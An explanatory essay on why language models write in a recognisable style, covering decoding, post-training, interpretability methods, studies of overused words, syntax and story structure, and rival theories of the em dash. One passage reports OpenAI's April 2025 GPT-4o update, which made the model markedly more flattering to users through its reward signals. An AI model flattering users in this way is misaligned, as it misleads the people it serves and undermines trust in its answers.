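# Why language models have a recognisable writing style, and what interpretability can and cannot explain about it

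## How a language model comes to write, and what would count as explaining its style

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people who read a lot of their output tend to start recognising it. Certain words appear more often than in human prose, as does negative parallelism, the sentence pattern that says what a thing is not and then what it is. Answers also tend to follow regular structures. A model's stylistic signature is the set of measurable habits of wording, syntax and structure that distinguishes its text from human text or from another model's. A tic is one overused item in that signature, such as a single word or sentence pattern.

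People disagree about where these signatures come from and how much of this anyone has explained. Understanding both disagreements requires knowing how a model picks its words, how training shapes that choice, and what researchers can observe inside the model as it chooses.

### Picking the next word

Take the sentence "The garden was not a luxury but a necessity." A model writes it in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Suppose it has reached "The garden was". The model now computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them, and a standard formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

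p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The score of token i is z_i. T is the temperature, a setting that whoever runs the model can change. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy case with only four tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. If those scores belonged to four candidates for the next word about the garden, the probabilities would come out like this:

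| Temperature | "not" | "full" | "quiet" | "seven" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

A separate procedure, the decoder, then picks a token. Greedy decoding takes the most likely one, so it would write "not" every time. Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so at temperature 1 it would write "not" in about 64 of 100 attempts. The model's scores are the same in both cases, so a moderate preference inside the model can produce a word some of the time or every time, depending on the decoding method.

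Greedy decoding looks only one step ahead, and according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) it produces flat text that easily falls into loops. Sampling from the whole vocabulary sometimes picks implausible tokens. If these together hold 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token passage will almost certainly contain at least one, and the model has to continue from that mistake. A common remedy, top-p sampling, keeps only the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold such as 0.9. With the garden scores at temperature 1, that rule discards "seven" and keeps the other three.

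The decoder appends the chosen token to the text, and the model scores the entire vocabulary again. Once the text reads "The garden was not a luxury", the word "but" is much more likely to come next than it was three words earlier. A verbal tic that spans half a sentence can therefore depend on one early choice of token.

### How training shapes the scores

In pre-training, a model predicts each next token in a huge collection of text. After each batch, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the learned numbers that determine its predictions, to reduce the error. The result is a base model. Türkoğlu (2026) stresses in *Large Language Models* that predicting text well does not by itself make a model helpful or truthful.

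Pretraining alone does not make a model sound like an assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, compares how two models continue the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The output of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, begins with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an executive order about faith-based organisations and fragments of what looks like a calendar page. The output of Tülu 3 405B, which has gone through the later stages, is a two-sentence answer.

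Those later stages are together called post-training, and a model that has been through them is a post-trained model (research papers also say "aligned", "instruct" or "instruction-tuned"). Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers token by token. The source of the examples matters a good deal for style. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's examples as ideal responses written by people or by existing models, so one model's tics could pass to its successor.

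Preference learning comes next. In the classic method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. The language model then writes answers and the reward model scores each one. That score is the reward signal, and training adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on the preferred and rejected answers. Another branch of post-training uses software to check answers, such as solutions to mathematics problems, and rewards those that pass.

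According to Lambert, supervised fine-tuning pushes the model towards one specific text, a token at a time, while preference learning compares whole responses and indicates only which is better. A tic such as negative parallelism can therefore spread without anyone writing it into an example answer, as long as answers that contain it score slightly higher on average, for whatever reason. Lambert describes preference learning as largely a matter of style, but a textbook's summary of a stage's purpose is weak evidence about where any particular tic came from.

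The people and signals behind the scores vary. Türkoğlu reports that OpenAI used about 40 labellers, mostly English speakers, for InstructGPT, the 2022 model that established the method. For the largest models in that project, supervised fine-tuning and preference learning together took less than 2% of the computing used for pre-training. That proportion is out of date for the strongest current models, since developers now use far more computing for reinforcement learning, but it shows that a model's manner can change with relatively little computing.

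### Looking inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each position in the text the model keeps a running vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. This is the residual stream. In slightly simplified form, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step at layer ℓ as

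h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Attention brings in information from earlier positions. The MLP, a small network within the layer, transforms the information already at its own position. After the last layer, the model computes a raw score for each token in the vocabulary by comparing the vector at the final position with that token's learned vector. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy case, the final vector is (1.0, 0.5). The learned vector for the top token, "not", is (2.0, 1.0), so its score is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5, as given above. Because each layer adds its output to the vector, researchers can split such a score, with some approximation, into the amounts that different components contributed.

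A direction is a line in this space of vectors along which some property is thought to vary. How far the current vector extends along the line measures how strongly the property is present. For instance, researchers have found a direction that moves a model towards or away from refusing a request. Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that can be used to change a model's behaviour need not be the only or main place where the model represents the property.

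Researchers can use ablation to test whether a component of a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, produces a stylistic habit. They remove the component and observe how the output changes. In the toy case, suppose someone suspects that the first of the two numbers promotes "not" and sets it to zero. With the rest of Hydari and Iqbal's numbers unchanged, the probability of "not" at temperature 1 falls from 64% to 29%, but the probability of "seven" rises from 2% to 17%. Because the ablation also did general damage, the drop alone is poor evidence that the first number specifically affected "not".

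Real experiments have the same problem on a larger scale, along with others. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, point out that a model may have redundant pathways, so ablating a component it uses can change nothing. They also discuss an experiment in which an edit changed a model's answer through a pathway that had been inactive before the edit.

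All this assumes that someone knows which direction to test. Individual neurons are a poor guide, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder tries to supply better candidates. It is a small extra network that rewrites an activation vector as a much longer list of numbers, almost all of them zero, and then rebuilds the original vector from that list. Its training minimises

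(rebuilding error)² + λ × (a penalty for using many entries)

where λ sets how heavily the penalty counts. Each entry in the list is a feature. A person or another language model looks at the passages where a feature is active and gives it a label, perhaps "a contrast is coming". Lamsiyah and colleagues treat such a label as a hypothesis, which has to predict the feature's behaviour on new passages, including ones chosen to trip it up.

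An autoencoder also loses information when it rebuilds a model's activations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that when researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features, GPT-4's predictions became about as poor as those of a model pre-trained with a tenth of the computation. The computation behind a stylistic tic could be in the part that the autoencoder failed to rebuild.

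### Three kinds of explanation

There are at least three different ways to explain why a model that overuses negative parallelism might write "The garden was not a luxury but a necessity".

A description states how often the pattern occurs and in what sort of text, commonly as an overrepresentation ratio (its frequency in model text divided by its frequency in comparable human text). Producing one requires only a sample of outputs and a fair comparison. The description can be precise and support good predictions about future answers without explaining where the habit came from.

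A training cause is whatever in the data or the rewards produced the habit. The natural test is to remove the pattern from the example answers, or have the graders mark it down, then retrain the model and count how often the habit appears. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish why a model did something on a given input from why it developed the behaviour, and they argue that most research on model internals addresses only the first question. They also warn that the question of which training examples were responsible has no single answer until one specifies what is held fixed. Data that a model meets late in training has more influence on it, so retraining on reshuffled data can give a different answer from examining the original run.

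OpenAI's account of a failed update in April 2025 gives an example of a training cause. The update made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, markedly more flattering, and the company began withdrawing it within days. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the main reward signal. This explanation is tentative but informative about training. OpenAI did not identify a computation inside the model that produced the flattery, and did not need to do so to reverse the update.

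An internal mechanism is the computation that produces the tic at a given moment. Explaining the mechanism behind the garden sentence would mean identifying which components made "not" more likely than "full" after "The garden was", and showing by intervention that they did so. Barez and colleagues note that most current methods for tracing such computations explain the choice of one specific token. Negative parallelism starts at "not" and finishes several words later, so a complete account of that first choice would still leave open whether the model had in any sense prepared the second half when it produced "not".

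Any of these explanations can exist without the others. A researcher could find a direction whose removal stops the pattern without knowing whether the pattern came from novels, web pages or graders, and someone else could show by retraining that the graders were responsible without knowing anything about the direction. The dispute over machine style is about which of the three anyone has achieved, but people use "explained" for all three, which makes it easy to present one as another.

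There are three main explanations for a model's stylistic habits. The first is that models repeat habits that were already common in their training text. The second is that human or automatic graders favoured certain turns of phrase, and training on their rewards amplified them. The third is that generating text word by word favours safe formulas, because a stock phrase is a likely continuation in so many contexts. All three could be partly right about the same habit. A pattern might enter through the training text, grow more common under the rewards, and appear almost every time at a low sampling temperature. Evidence for one explanation therefore counts against another only where the two predict different things.

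### Detection and attribution

Readers also want to put stylistic signatures to use, and two tasks are easy to run together. Detection asks whether a machine wrote a text. Attribution asks which model, or which family of models, wrote it. (Interpretability researchers use "attribution" for other things too, such as tracing an output back to particular input words or training examples.)

Detection and attribution use different parts of a signature. A habit that every assistant shares helps detect machine-written text but doesn't show which assistant wrote it. A punctuation habit peculiar to one model may identify that model, but it doesn't help detect text from the others. The two tasks also produce different errors. A detector, which is software that estimates whether a text came from a machine, can misclassify human writing, and its false positive rate is the share of human texts it wrongly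 labels machine-written. An attribution method usually chooses from a list of candidate models, so its best guess is wrong if the true source isn't on the list.

Neither task strictly requires knowing a training cause or a mechanism. Counting can be enough if the counts stay stable. But a developer can change a model's habits with a new round of post-training, and a description of last year's outputs doesn't show which will remain.

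## What is distinctive about machine prose, and how much of it lasts

In *Verbal tics in frontier language models*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) define a verbal tic as an expression that keeps recurring although it is "only weakly tied to local communicative need". The word "chain" in a bicycle manual is not a tic, even if it appears on every page, because the subject requires it. To show that an expression is a tic, a researcher needs a baseline of human writing of the same kind for similar readers. How odd a model looks depends heavily on that baseline, and this is clearest with single words.

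### Words, and the trouble with ratios

For a pattern p with frequency f, the overrepresentation ratio is

ρ(p) = f_model(p) / f_human(p)

*Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025) compared how often models and people use particular words and phrases, based on 2,000 pieces of creative writing per model, all written to story prompts from Reddit. The human rates for single words came from wordfreq, a database of general word frequencies, and those for phrases came from Reddit stories and the old books in Project Gutenberg. Gemma-3-12b, a small open model from Google, used the name "Elara" at 85,513 times the human rate. The ratio was 3,833 for "unsettlingly" and 1,192 for "heart hammered ribs" (the count leaves out small words such as "against").

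The ratio of 85,513 for "Elara" is less strange than it looks. Suppose people write the name once in every 100 million words. The model would then write it about 855 times per million words, or about once every 1,200 words. That rate is ordinary for the name of a story's main character, though it is odd that so many stories use the same name. If the human text contained the name twice per 100 million words, the ratio would fall to about 42,800 without any change in the model.

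Common patterns have the opposite problem, because a frequency cannot exceed 1 and so the ratio cannot exceed 1 / f_human. A word that makes up 2% of human prose could never have a ratio above 50, even if the model wrote nothing else. Paech and colleagues report that "It's not X, it's Y" is 6.3 times as common in some models as in human writing, and that number is modest partly because people already used the pattern often. The single-word figures also compare fiction with language in general, and "shimmered" is presumably more common in stories than in emails. The phrase figures are more reliable because they compare stories mostly with stories.

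Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, uses a tighter baseline. Juzek took news sentences from 2020 and 2021, cut each in half, and had GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, continue from the first half. The journalist's own second half served as the comparison. Adding ½ to both counts avoids division by zero, and Juzek ignores words that the model used in fewer than 20 continuations. Four of the top ten English words show what the ratio rewards:

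| Word | Human continuations (of 100,000) | Model continuations (of 100,000) | Smoothed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| additionally | 0 | 421 | 843 |
| emphasize | 16 | 5,180 | 314 |
| revolutionize | 0 | 59 | 119 |
| personalize | 1 | 74 | 50 |

"Additionally" tops the list, but a reader would see "emphasize" twelve times as often. "Additionally" never appears in the human halves, and a single occurrence there would have cut its ratio from 843 to 281. Its absence may also be partly due to the design, since people tend to put "additionally" at the start of a sentence and the human text here consists of second halves. Juzek therefore also reports the difference between the machine and human rates, which highlights the words that add most to the volume of machine vocabulary.

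### The same meanings in other languages

Juzek repeated the procedure in 34 languages. Verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" were among the 200 most overused content words in 24 of them, including Chinese, Finnish, Turkish and Indonesian. Nouns for importance or priority were on the list in 20 languages, and adjectives meaning "innovative" in 18. Juzek matched these words by hand with the help of Google Translate, starting from concepts prominent in the English list, which makes agreement easier to find. An automatic comparison of meanings supported the same result, but more weakly. The English words' best matches in the other languages' lists scored 0.730 on average, against 0.668 for randomly chosen English words.

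So at least part of the habit attaches to a meaning rather than to a particular English word. Who writes "delve" in English can't alone explain the Finnish list. Juzek suggests that a common post-training stage, English-heavy training text and shared internal representations could each carry a preference across languages, but the study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Some of what people call AI vocabulary is specific to OpenAI's GPT models. Juzek compared how different runs ranked the English words, on a scale where 1 means identical order. Runs on fresh samples of sentences scored about 0.96. Anthropic's Claude Haiku scored 0.85 against GPT-4.1-mini, while Google's Gemini scored only 0.46 against it.

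### Sentences that are hard to read

Word lists do not capture a more recent complaint, which is that model prose has become tiring to follow. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, counted constructions that psychologists of language associate with slow or mistaken reading. These are some of them, with examples from the models' own replies:

| Construction | Example | Difficulty for the reader |
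|---|---|---|
| Object relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" | The object comes before its verb, with no word to mark the clause |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | The reader has to reclassify the word |
| Inanimate subject with a verb for living things | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail" | Readers use animacy to work out who is doing what |
| Three or more stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" | It is unclear at first which noun modifies which |
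| Long dependency | "A cat who can always get up and away is…" | "Cat" has to stay in memory until "is" |

The researchers also counted adjacent word pairs that never occur in a large reference corpus of human text. Nine large recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Z.ai and Moonshot AI held conversations with a simulated user, fixed bugs in real software projects and wrote school essays. Five small open models did some of the same work.

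Some of the human texts used for comparison matched the models' writing better than others. Clark and colleagues compared the chats with film subtitles and the coding sessions with StackExchange, a question-and-answer site. The essays had the closest match, 2,934 essays by American school students on the same assignments, all with one of the top two scores. All nine large models used more inanimate subjects with animate verbs and more rare word sequences than the students, the only human group measured on these two features. In conversation, most of the nine also had longer dependencies and more stacked nouns than the subtitles did, but film dialogue rarely contains the kind of advice found in the chats, so genre could account for some of that gap.

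To get round the lack of a perfect human match, the researchers translated every model sentence into Japanese and back by machine. This changes the wording but keeps the content roughly fixed, so if a construction becomes rarer, the model had another way to say the same thing. Rare word pairs, nouns used as verbs and inanimate subjects mostly became less common, as did relative clauses without "that". Relative clauses with "that" became more common, which suggests that models leave the word out when it is optional. Machine translation tends to flatten anyone's prose, so the drop alone proves little. The differences between models are better evidence. Text from Meta's small Llama models barely changed, while in the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo family, the effect on word sequences grew from the base model to the instruction-tuned model and again to the reasoning model.

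Clark and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and code favours dense phrasing, because software checks the answer and nobody needs to enjoy the prose. They tested whether pressure of this kind can reach grammar at all. A small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, had to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences, and its reward was 1 for a correct sentence minus a penalty λ for each token. "The book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote" both counted as correct, so only length separated them. In theory, the best policy under this reward changes the odds of the short version as follows:

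new odds = old odds × exp(λΔ / β)

Here Δ is the number of tokens saved, and β sets how strongly a second term holds the model close to its original behaviour. With the largest penalty in the experiment (λ = 0.1) and β = 0.04, saving one token raises the odds about twelvefold, which turns an even split into roughly 92 to 8.

The trained models shifted towards the shorter versions. At every length penalty above zero, models trained without the restraining term dropped "that" over 98% of the time in both of the "that" constructions they had practised. The preference spread to other phrases with an optional "that", but to only one of four unrelated constructions, and only without the restraining term. A penalty on length can therefore explain a missing "that". The experiment offers no comparable evidence for stacked nouns or conversations that loop back on themselves, and it can't show what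 rewards the commercial developers used.

It is less certain whether people find such text harder to read. Clark and colleagues counted constructions and did not test readers. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) estimated reading times from the properties of texts and found a higher predicted time per word for model text, which used longer and rarer words. But the words were also 6.51% more predictable from their context, which should make reading easier. This can be true even though Clark and colleagues found rare word pairs, because their measures consider at most three adjacent words at a time, and an odd pair may still be easy to guess from the whole passage.

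### How the stories go

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026), a project of the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind, tests whether machine-written fiction is still distinctive when the wording is set aside. The project started with 10,272 published short stories. A language model worked out a writing prompt from each one, and five models from different companies each wrote a story for every prompt. This gave about 61,600 stories, including the originals, of roughly 5,000 words each.

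The researchers then had a model compare 600 of the stories in outline and propose questions that might help tell the sources apart, such as how often the narrative jumps in time. Merging duplicates left 304 questions, or features, which another model answered for every story. Human checkers agreed well with its answers on a sample of 240. The researchers then trained a classifier to separate human from machine stories using only the answers.

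They scored their classifier with macro-F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms for each class and then averages the two classes. Machine stories outnumber human ones five to one, so a classifier that always answered "machine" would be right 83% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about 45%. Their classifier scored 96.0% with all 304 features and 93.2% after they removed the 47 that concerned style.

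Many of the differences are easy to recognise. Narrators explained the theme outright in 77% of the machine stories, compared with 52% of the human ones. The machine stories also had no subplots in 79% of cases, compared with 57% for the human stories. Emotion was conveyed mainly through the body, such as a tightening chest for fear, in 81% of the machine stories and 38% of the human ones.

Cleaning up the prose hid little of this. When the researchers had Gemini rewrite clichés, purple passages and similar faults in 278 of its own stories, the classifier's score fell from 95.5% to 93.9%. Wording is still the easier clue in unedited text, where a simple classifier based on word frequencies scored 99.7%.

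The human stories are not a perfect control. Their authors never saw the prompts, while the models had only a short premise to work from, and a thin premise might itself encourage a single plot line. The shared prompts also complicate the finding that the five models resemble one another. Payam (2026), in *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts*, reanalysed 51,240 of the machine stories with the index

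(D_matched − D_same) / D_matched

D_same is the average distance between two models' stories written to the same prompt, and D_matched is the distance when the prompts are different but similar in meaning. The index averaged 0.409, so sharing the exact prompt brought stories about 41% closer together. The index fell to 0.250 when Payam kept only the 690 prompts with a very similar counterpart. Payam treats the remaining effect as convergence between the models relative to these controls, but not as a tendency independent of the prompts. A detailed prompt could also produce this convergence by fixing the point of view or the central conflict for every model.

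This objection is weaker against the gap between people and models. The prompts came from the human stories, so they should have pulled the models towards the human versions. Russell and colleagues still found each of the five models closer on average to every other model than to the human writers.

### Which habits last

Russell and colleagues call surface style "increasingly fleeting" and expect narrative habits to be more durable. Their evidence for this durability is that the habits resist editing. They tested only one version of each model, so they could not observe whether the habits persist across versions.

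Researchers have counted words and punctuation across model versions. The largest such study is *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), published by Graphite, a marketing firm that sells search optimisation and has a commercial interest in the subject. Druck and two colleagues compared 10,000 human articles with 90,000 on the same topics, 10,000 from each of nine models, to find words and short phrases that the models overused. Matching the topics is a sound precaution, because differences in subject matter can otherwise look like verbal habits. Graphite has published the data.

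GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, used em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT. In the same articles it used corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" about twelve times as often as people. Graphite describes this as talking about what things aren't. The twelvefold figure isn't comparable with the 6.3 in *Antislop*, because Graphite's category is broader than negative parallelism. It includes "rather than", which fits into many sentences that don't deny anything first.

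Independent counts support the finding about em dashes. Gruber (2026), a technology blogger, quotes a study in *The Economist* from before Astra's release, which found that ChatGPT used markedly fewer em dashes than any other writer in the comparison and that only Claude used more than people. Graphite puts Claude Opus 5 at about the human rate. *Your dashes suggest which model you're copy-pasting from*, a hobbyist's count by Keleher, reports that the dash rate fell from 0.182% in GPT-4.1 to 0.134% in GPT-5 and 0.071% in GPT-5.5. The rate in the older GPT-4o was only 0.056%, so it rose before it fell. Keleher calls the analysis superficial. None of these counts covers corrective phrases, so the twelvefold figure for those rests on Graphite alone for now.

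Graphite found more broadly that tells change from one model to the next. Eleven well-known tells, including "delve", weakened by 21% to 50% on average across the three model families it followed. But Astra had about 3,700 tells, slightly more than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the two models shared only 45% of their combined tells. For example, Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, which used "need not" 17 times as often as Sol.

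The 45% probably exaggerates the change, because a phrase just above the cut-off in one model and just below it in the next counts as a difference. Juzek compared whole rankings instead and found much more continuity among older models. The rankings of overused words for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1-mini had an agreement of 0.92. General preferences in vocabulary may last through several versions even as individual phrases change.

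Syntax can also change quickly. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Opus 5 on 19 of Clark and colleagues' 21 comparisons of difficult features, although only eight of the differences exceeded the statistical uncertainty. Between Opus 4 and Opus 5, a different measure had moved in the opposite direction, with Graphite's score for mannered prose rising 19%. A model's style can even change while its name stays the same. Wu and colleagues note that Xiaomi released MiMo-V2.6-Pro on 22 September 2026 and three days later replaced it, under the same name, with a version meant to be less repetitive.

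The human baseline in these ratios also changes. Juzek found that the 20 most overused words in each language became 15.1% more common in news writing between 2020–21 and 2023–24 on average, while comparison words became 4.5% less common. On the English-language web, em dashes rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words between early 2023 and early 2026, and negative parallelism from 0.9 to 2.4, according to Pew Research Center's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked*. Those pages mix human writing with the output of many models, old and new, which could explain why em dashes kept spreading online after OpenAI's models had begun to drop them. Using recent web text as the human baseline will therefore give smaller ratios, even for a model that has not changed.

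"The AI style" is a loose name for several habits, some of which last longer than others. Em dashes became much rarer in OpenAI's models within a few versions, while GPT-6 Astra used corrective phrases about twelve times as often as people do. A preference for words about emphasis and importance appears in two dozen languages. A single cause is unlikely to explain all these habits, so an explanation that works for one may fail for the others.

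## The view that models repeat the text they were trained on

The simplest explanation of a model's writing habits is that it learned them from its pre-training text. Pre-training reduces the model's prediction error, which is smallest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in that text. If the text has two em dashes per 1,000 words, a perfect base model sampled at temperature 1 will also average two per 1,000. On this view, readers notice a habit because the training text differs from the text they are used to.

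There is good evidence that models' sentence patterns come from their training text. In *Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text*, Shaib, Elazar and colleagues (2024) looked for recurring sequences of parts of speech in the output of OLMo, an early open model whose training data is public. One such sequence is shared by "a romantic comedy about a corporate executive" and "a humorous insight into the perceived class". About three quarters of OLMo's recurring sequences were among the most common ones in a sample of its pre-training data, compared with about 35% of those in human-written text. The model had learned these sequences by its first saved checkpoint, after 4 billion tokens.

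But OLMo also used such templates more often than the human writers did. Copying alone can't explain that, because it would only reproduce the rate in the training text. For copying to explain why a model overuses something, some of its training text must be unusually full of it. For the em dash, people have suggested old books and web pages written in markdown.

### Older books

In the blog post *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?*, Goedecke notes that GPT-4o used about ten times as many em dashes as GPT-3.5, and that GPT-4.1 used still more. A general property of language models therefore can't fully explain the habit, because GPT-3.5 was also a language model.

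Goedecke rejects several explanations for models' use of em dashes before proposing another. The first is that em dashes are common in English, but then nobody would have noticed them in machine text. The second is that a dash lets a sentence continue in almost any way, but so do other punctuation marks. The third is that dashes save tokens by replacing connectives such as "therefore". Its supporters cite a test in which models' paraphrases of sentences with dashes came out longer. Goedecke replies that paraphrasing may lengthen any sentence, and that a model could save tokens by waffling less.

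Another theory is that models' em dashes come from the dialect of the people who rated answers for OpenAI, many of them in Kenya and Nigeria. Goedecke found 0.22 em dashes per 1,000 words in a collection of Nigerian English, against an estimated 2.5 to 2.75 for English in general. This count does not support the theory, though the two figures probably come from different kinds of text, and raters may like a mark they seldom type.

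The chief executive of Medium, a blogging platform, has suggested that the site is responsible for models' em dashes because it turns two typed hyphens into one. Goedecke answers that this would affect which character a model prints, but wouldn't explain why models interrupt their sentences so often. Scanning software that misreads hyphens as dashes doesn't explain it either, because a model trained on those errors would put dashes inside compound words.

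Goedecke's own explanation is that developers began scanning printed books between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and that these books were older than the pirated ebooks they had used before. Their age would matter because dashes in English peaked at about 3.5 per 1,000 words around 1860. Court filings show that Anthropic started scanning in February 2024, and Goedecke assumes that OpenAI did something similar. It is plausible that the scanned books were older, at least for free text. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the supply of English text available for training peaks in the century before 1930, largely because of copyright law.

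The main problem is that GPT-4.1 uses dashes more often than old books did. Those books could explain some of the habit, but something else must have increased it. At their peak, dashes were only 27% to 40% more common than in recent English, so a model trained only on books from 1860 should write about 3.5 per 1,000 words. GPT-4o is not far above that, at 4.1 in one count, but GPT-4.1 is at 10.6. Even *Moby-Dick*, which Goedecke mentions for its 1,728 em dashes, has only about 8 per 1,000 words.

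Goedecke acknowledges other weaknesses. He is guessing when OpenAI began scanning, and if models learned their punctuation from Victorian books, the rest of their prose sounds oddly modern. He also mentions an interview in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had added more em dashes because people liked them. If that is right, the high rate was partly a product decision.

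### Markdown leaking into prose

Markdown is a way of formatting plain text, with hash signs for headings and asterisks for bold. Gruber, the technology blogger whose post on em dashes came up in the previous section, published it in 2004. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, argues that the em dash is a remnant of markdown, in five steps:

1. Training text is full of markdown, especially from sites such as GitHub and Stack Exchange that developers value for quality.
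2. Models learn markdown's way of organising text along with its symbols. Dashes in markdown usually mark a boundary, such as the start of a list item or a break between sections.
3. The em dash is also ordinary punctuation. When a user asks for plain prose, headings and bullet points disappear, but the dash can stay.
4. Post-training then strengthens or weakens the habit, depending on what each developer rewards.
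5. The corpus and the rewards therefore explain different things. The corpus made the dash available, and the rewards determined how often the model uses it.

Freeburg has no figure for how much of the training text is in markdown, and concedes that the em dash is not part of markdown's syntax. Freeburg's claim is about a general association between dashes and boundaries.

To test it, Freeburg had twelve models from five providers write essays of about 1,000 words on ten everyday topics. Each model wrote one set with no further instruction and another after being told to use flowing paragraphs and no markdown. These are some of the results, all per 1,000 words:

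| Model | Em dashes, no instruction | Em dashes, markdown forbidden | Markdown features, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 | 6.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 | 1.47 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 4.16 | 4.23 | 6.03 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Under this instruction, every model stopped using markdown except Claude Haiku 3.5, which still used a little. In a follow-up with four of the models, Freeburg also explicitly banned em dashes. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 stopped using them, while GPT-4.1 still used 3.86 per 1,000 words and DeepSeek V3 used 1.57.

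Eight published essays by human writers averaged 3.23 per 1,000 words, but ranged from 0.33 to 17.12. GPT-4.1 is therefore well above the average but still within the range of individual writers. It seems unusual because it writes this way about everything and the pattern is hard to suppress.

Freeburg takes the persistence of dashes in GPT-4.1 as a sign that they are a hidden form of markdown. But the same result would appear if dashes had nothing to do with markdown, because a model told to avoid headings would drop the headings and keep punctuating as before. Claude's results arguably fit the theory better, since its dashes nearly vanished along with the formatting, as they might if both had a common source. However, the request for "flowing prose" could also have changed Claude's punctuation directly.

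The comparison between models gives the theory some support. In Freeburg's figures for the uninstructed essays, markdown and em dash use have a correlation of about 0.57 across all twelve models. But twelve models are few, and those from the same company are hardly independent. There are also clear exceptions. For example, GPT-4o Mini used six times as much markdown as Claude Opus 4.6 but fewer than half as many dashes. This evidence is only about behaviour, because Freeburg did not look inside any model for a computation that dashes and list markers share.

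The Llama models are harder to explain. Freeburg assumes that their training text was as full of markdown as other models', yet they wrote no em dashes, or double hyphens in their place, in about 40,000 words. Freeburg also ran the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has had no post-training. It produced 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words, while the post-trained version again produced none.

The zero is convincing because it also appeared in the main experiment. The rate of 0.49 per 1,000 words comes from four em dashes in 8,186 words, which could be two asides in a single essay. It is also low if the model learned the habit from the web. A student's count for the McGill Office for Science and Society's *Why Did LLMs Steal Our Em-Dashes?* found about 1.6 em dashes per 1,000 words in OpenWebText, a public collection that imitates model training data. At that rate, the base model would have written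 about 13.

This one small model shows that post-training can erase the habit. The theory also requires post-training to magnify it, which Freeburg did not test on a model that uses many dashes. OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the base versions of their models, but DeepSeek has released the base version of DeepSeek V3, so its use of dashes can be compared before and after post-training. OpenAI has reduced the habit in its own models. GPT-5.4 uses far fewer dashes than GPT-4.1, and Engadget reported in November 2025 that Altman had said ChatGPT would finally follow users' instructions to avoid them.

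Freeburg acknowledges that the argument is hard to falsify, because it can explain many dashes as post-training amplifying what the corpus put there and few dashes as post-training suppressing it. As a better test, Freeburg proposes looking at a model trained on text with very little markdown, such as books. If the argument is right, that model should use few dashes even before post-training. Freeburg knew of no suitable model in March 2026, but one appeared the following month.

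### What a corpus leaves in a base model

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on English text from before 1931, and a second model with the same architecture trained on modern web pages. Since the two differ mainly in their training text, comparing them shows fairly directly how a corpus affects a base model.

Underwood and colleagues tested both on writing from 1831 to 1930. Each question offered a passage from a real historical source alongside others that were wrong or anachronistic, and the researchers checked which one the model assigned the highest probability. On fill-in-the-gap questions, Talkie ranked the real passage first 39.5% of the time and its twin did so 18.2% of the time. On questions that called for a short piece in the voice of a particular period and social setting, the figures were 24.9% and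 13.6%. Models trained on modern text can do worse than chance here because they assign higher probability to the modern-sounding answer.

Counting the em dashes in Talkie's writing could also help distinguish between the two em dash theories. Its corpus is rich in old books and should contain almost no markdown, so Goedecke's theory predicts more dashes than in its twin's writing and Freeburg's predicts fewer. The count would be easy, although old scans often garble punctuation, and it would not show what post-training adds.

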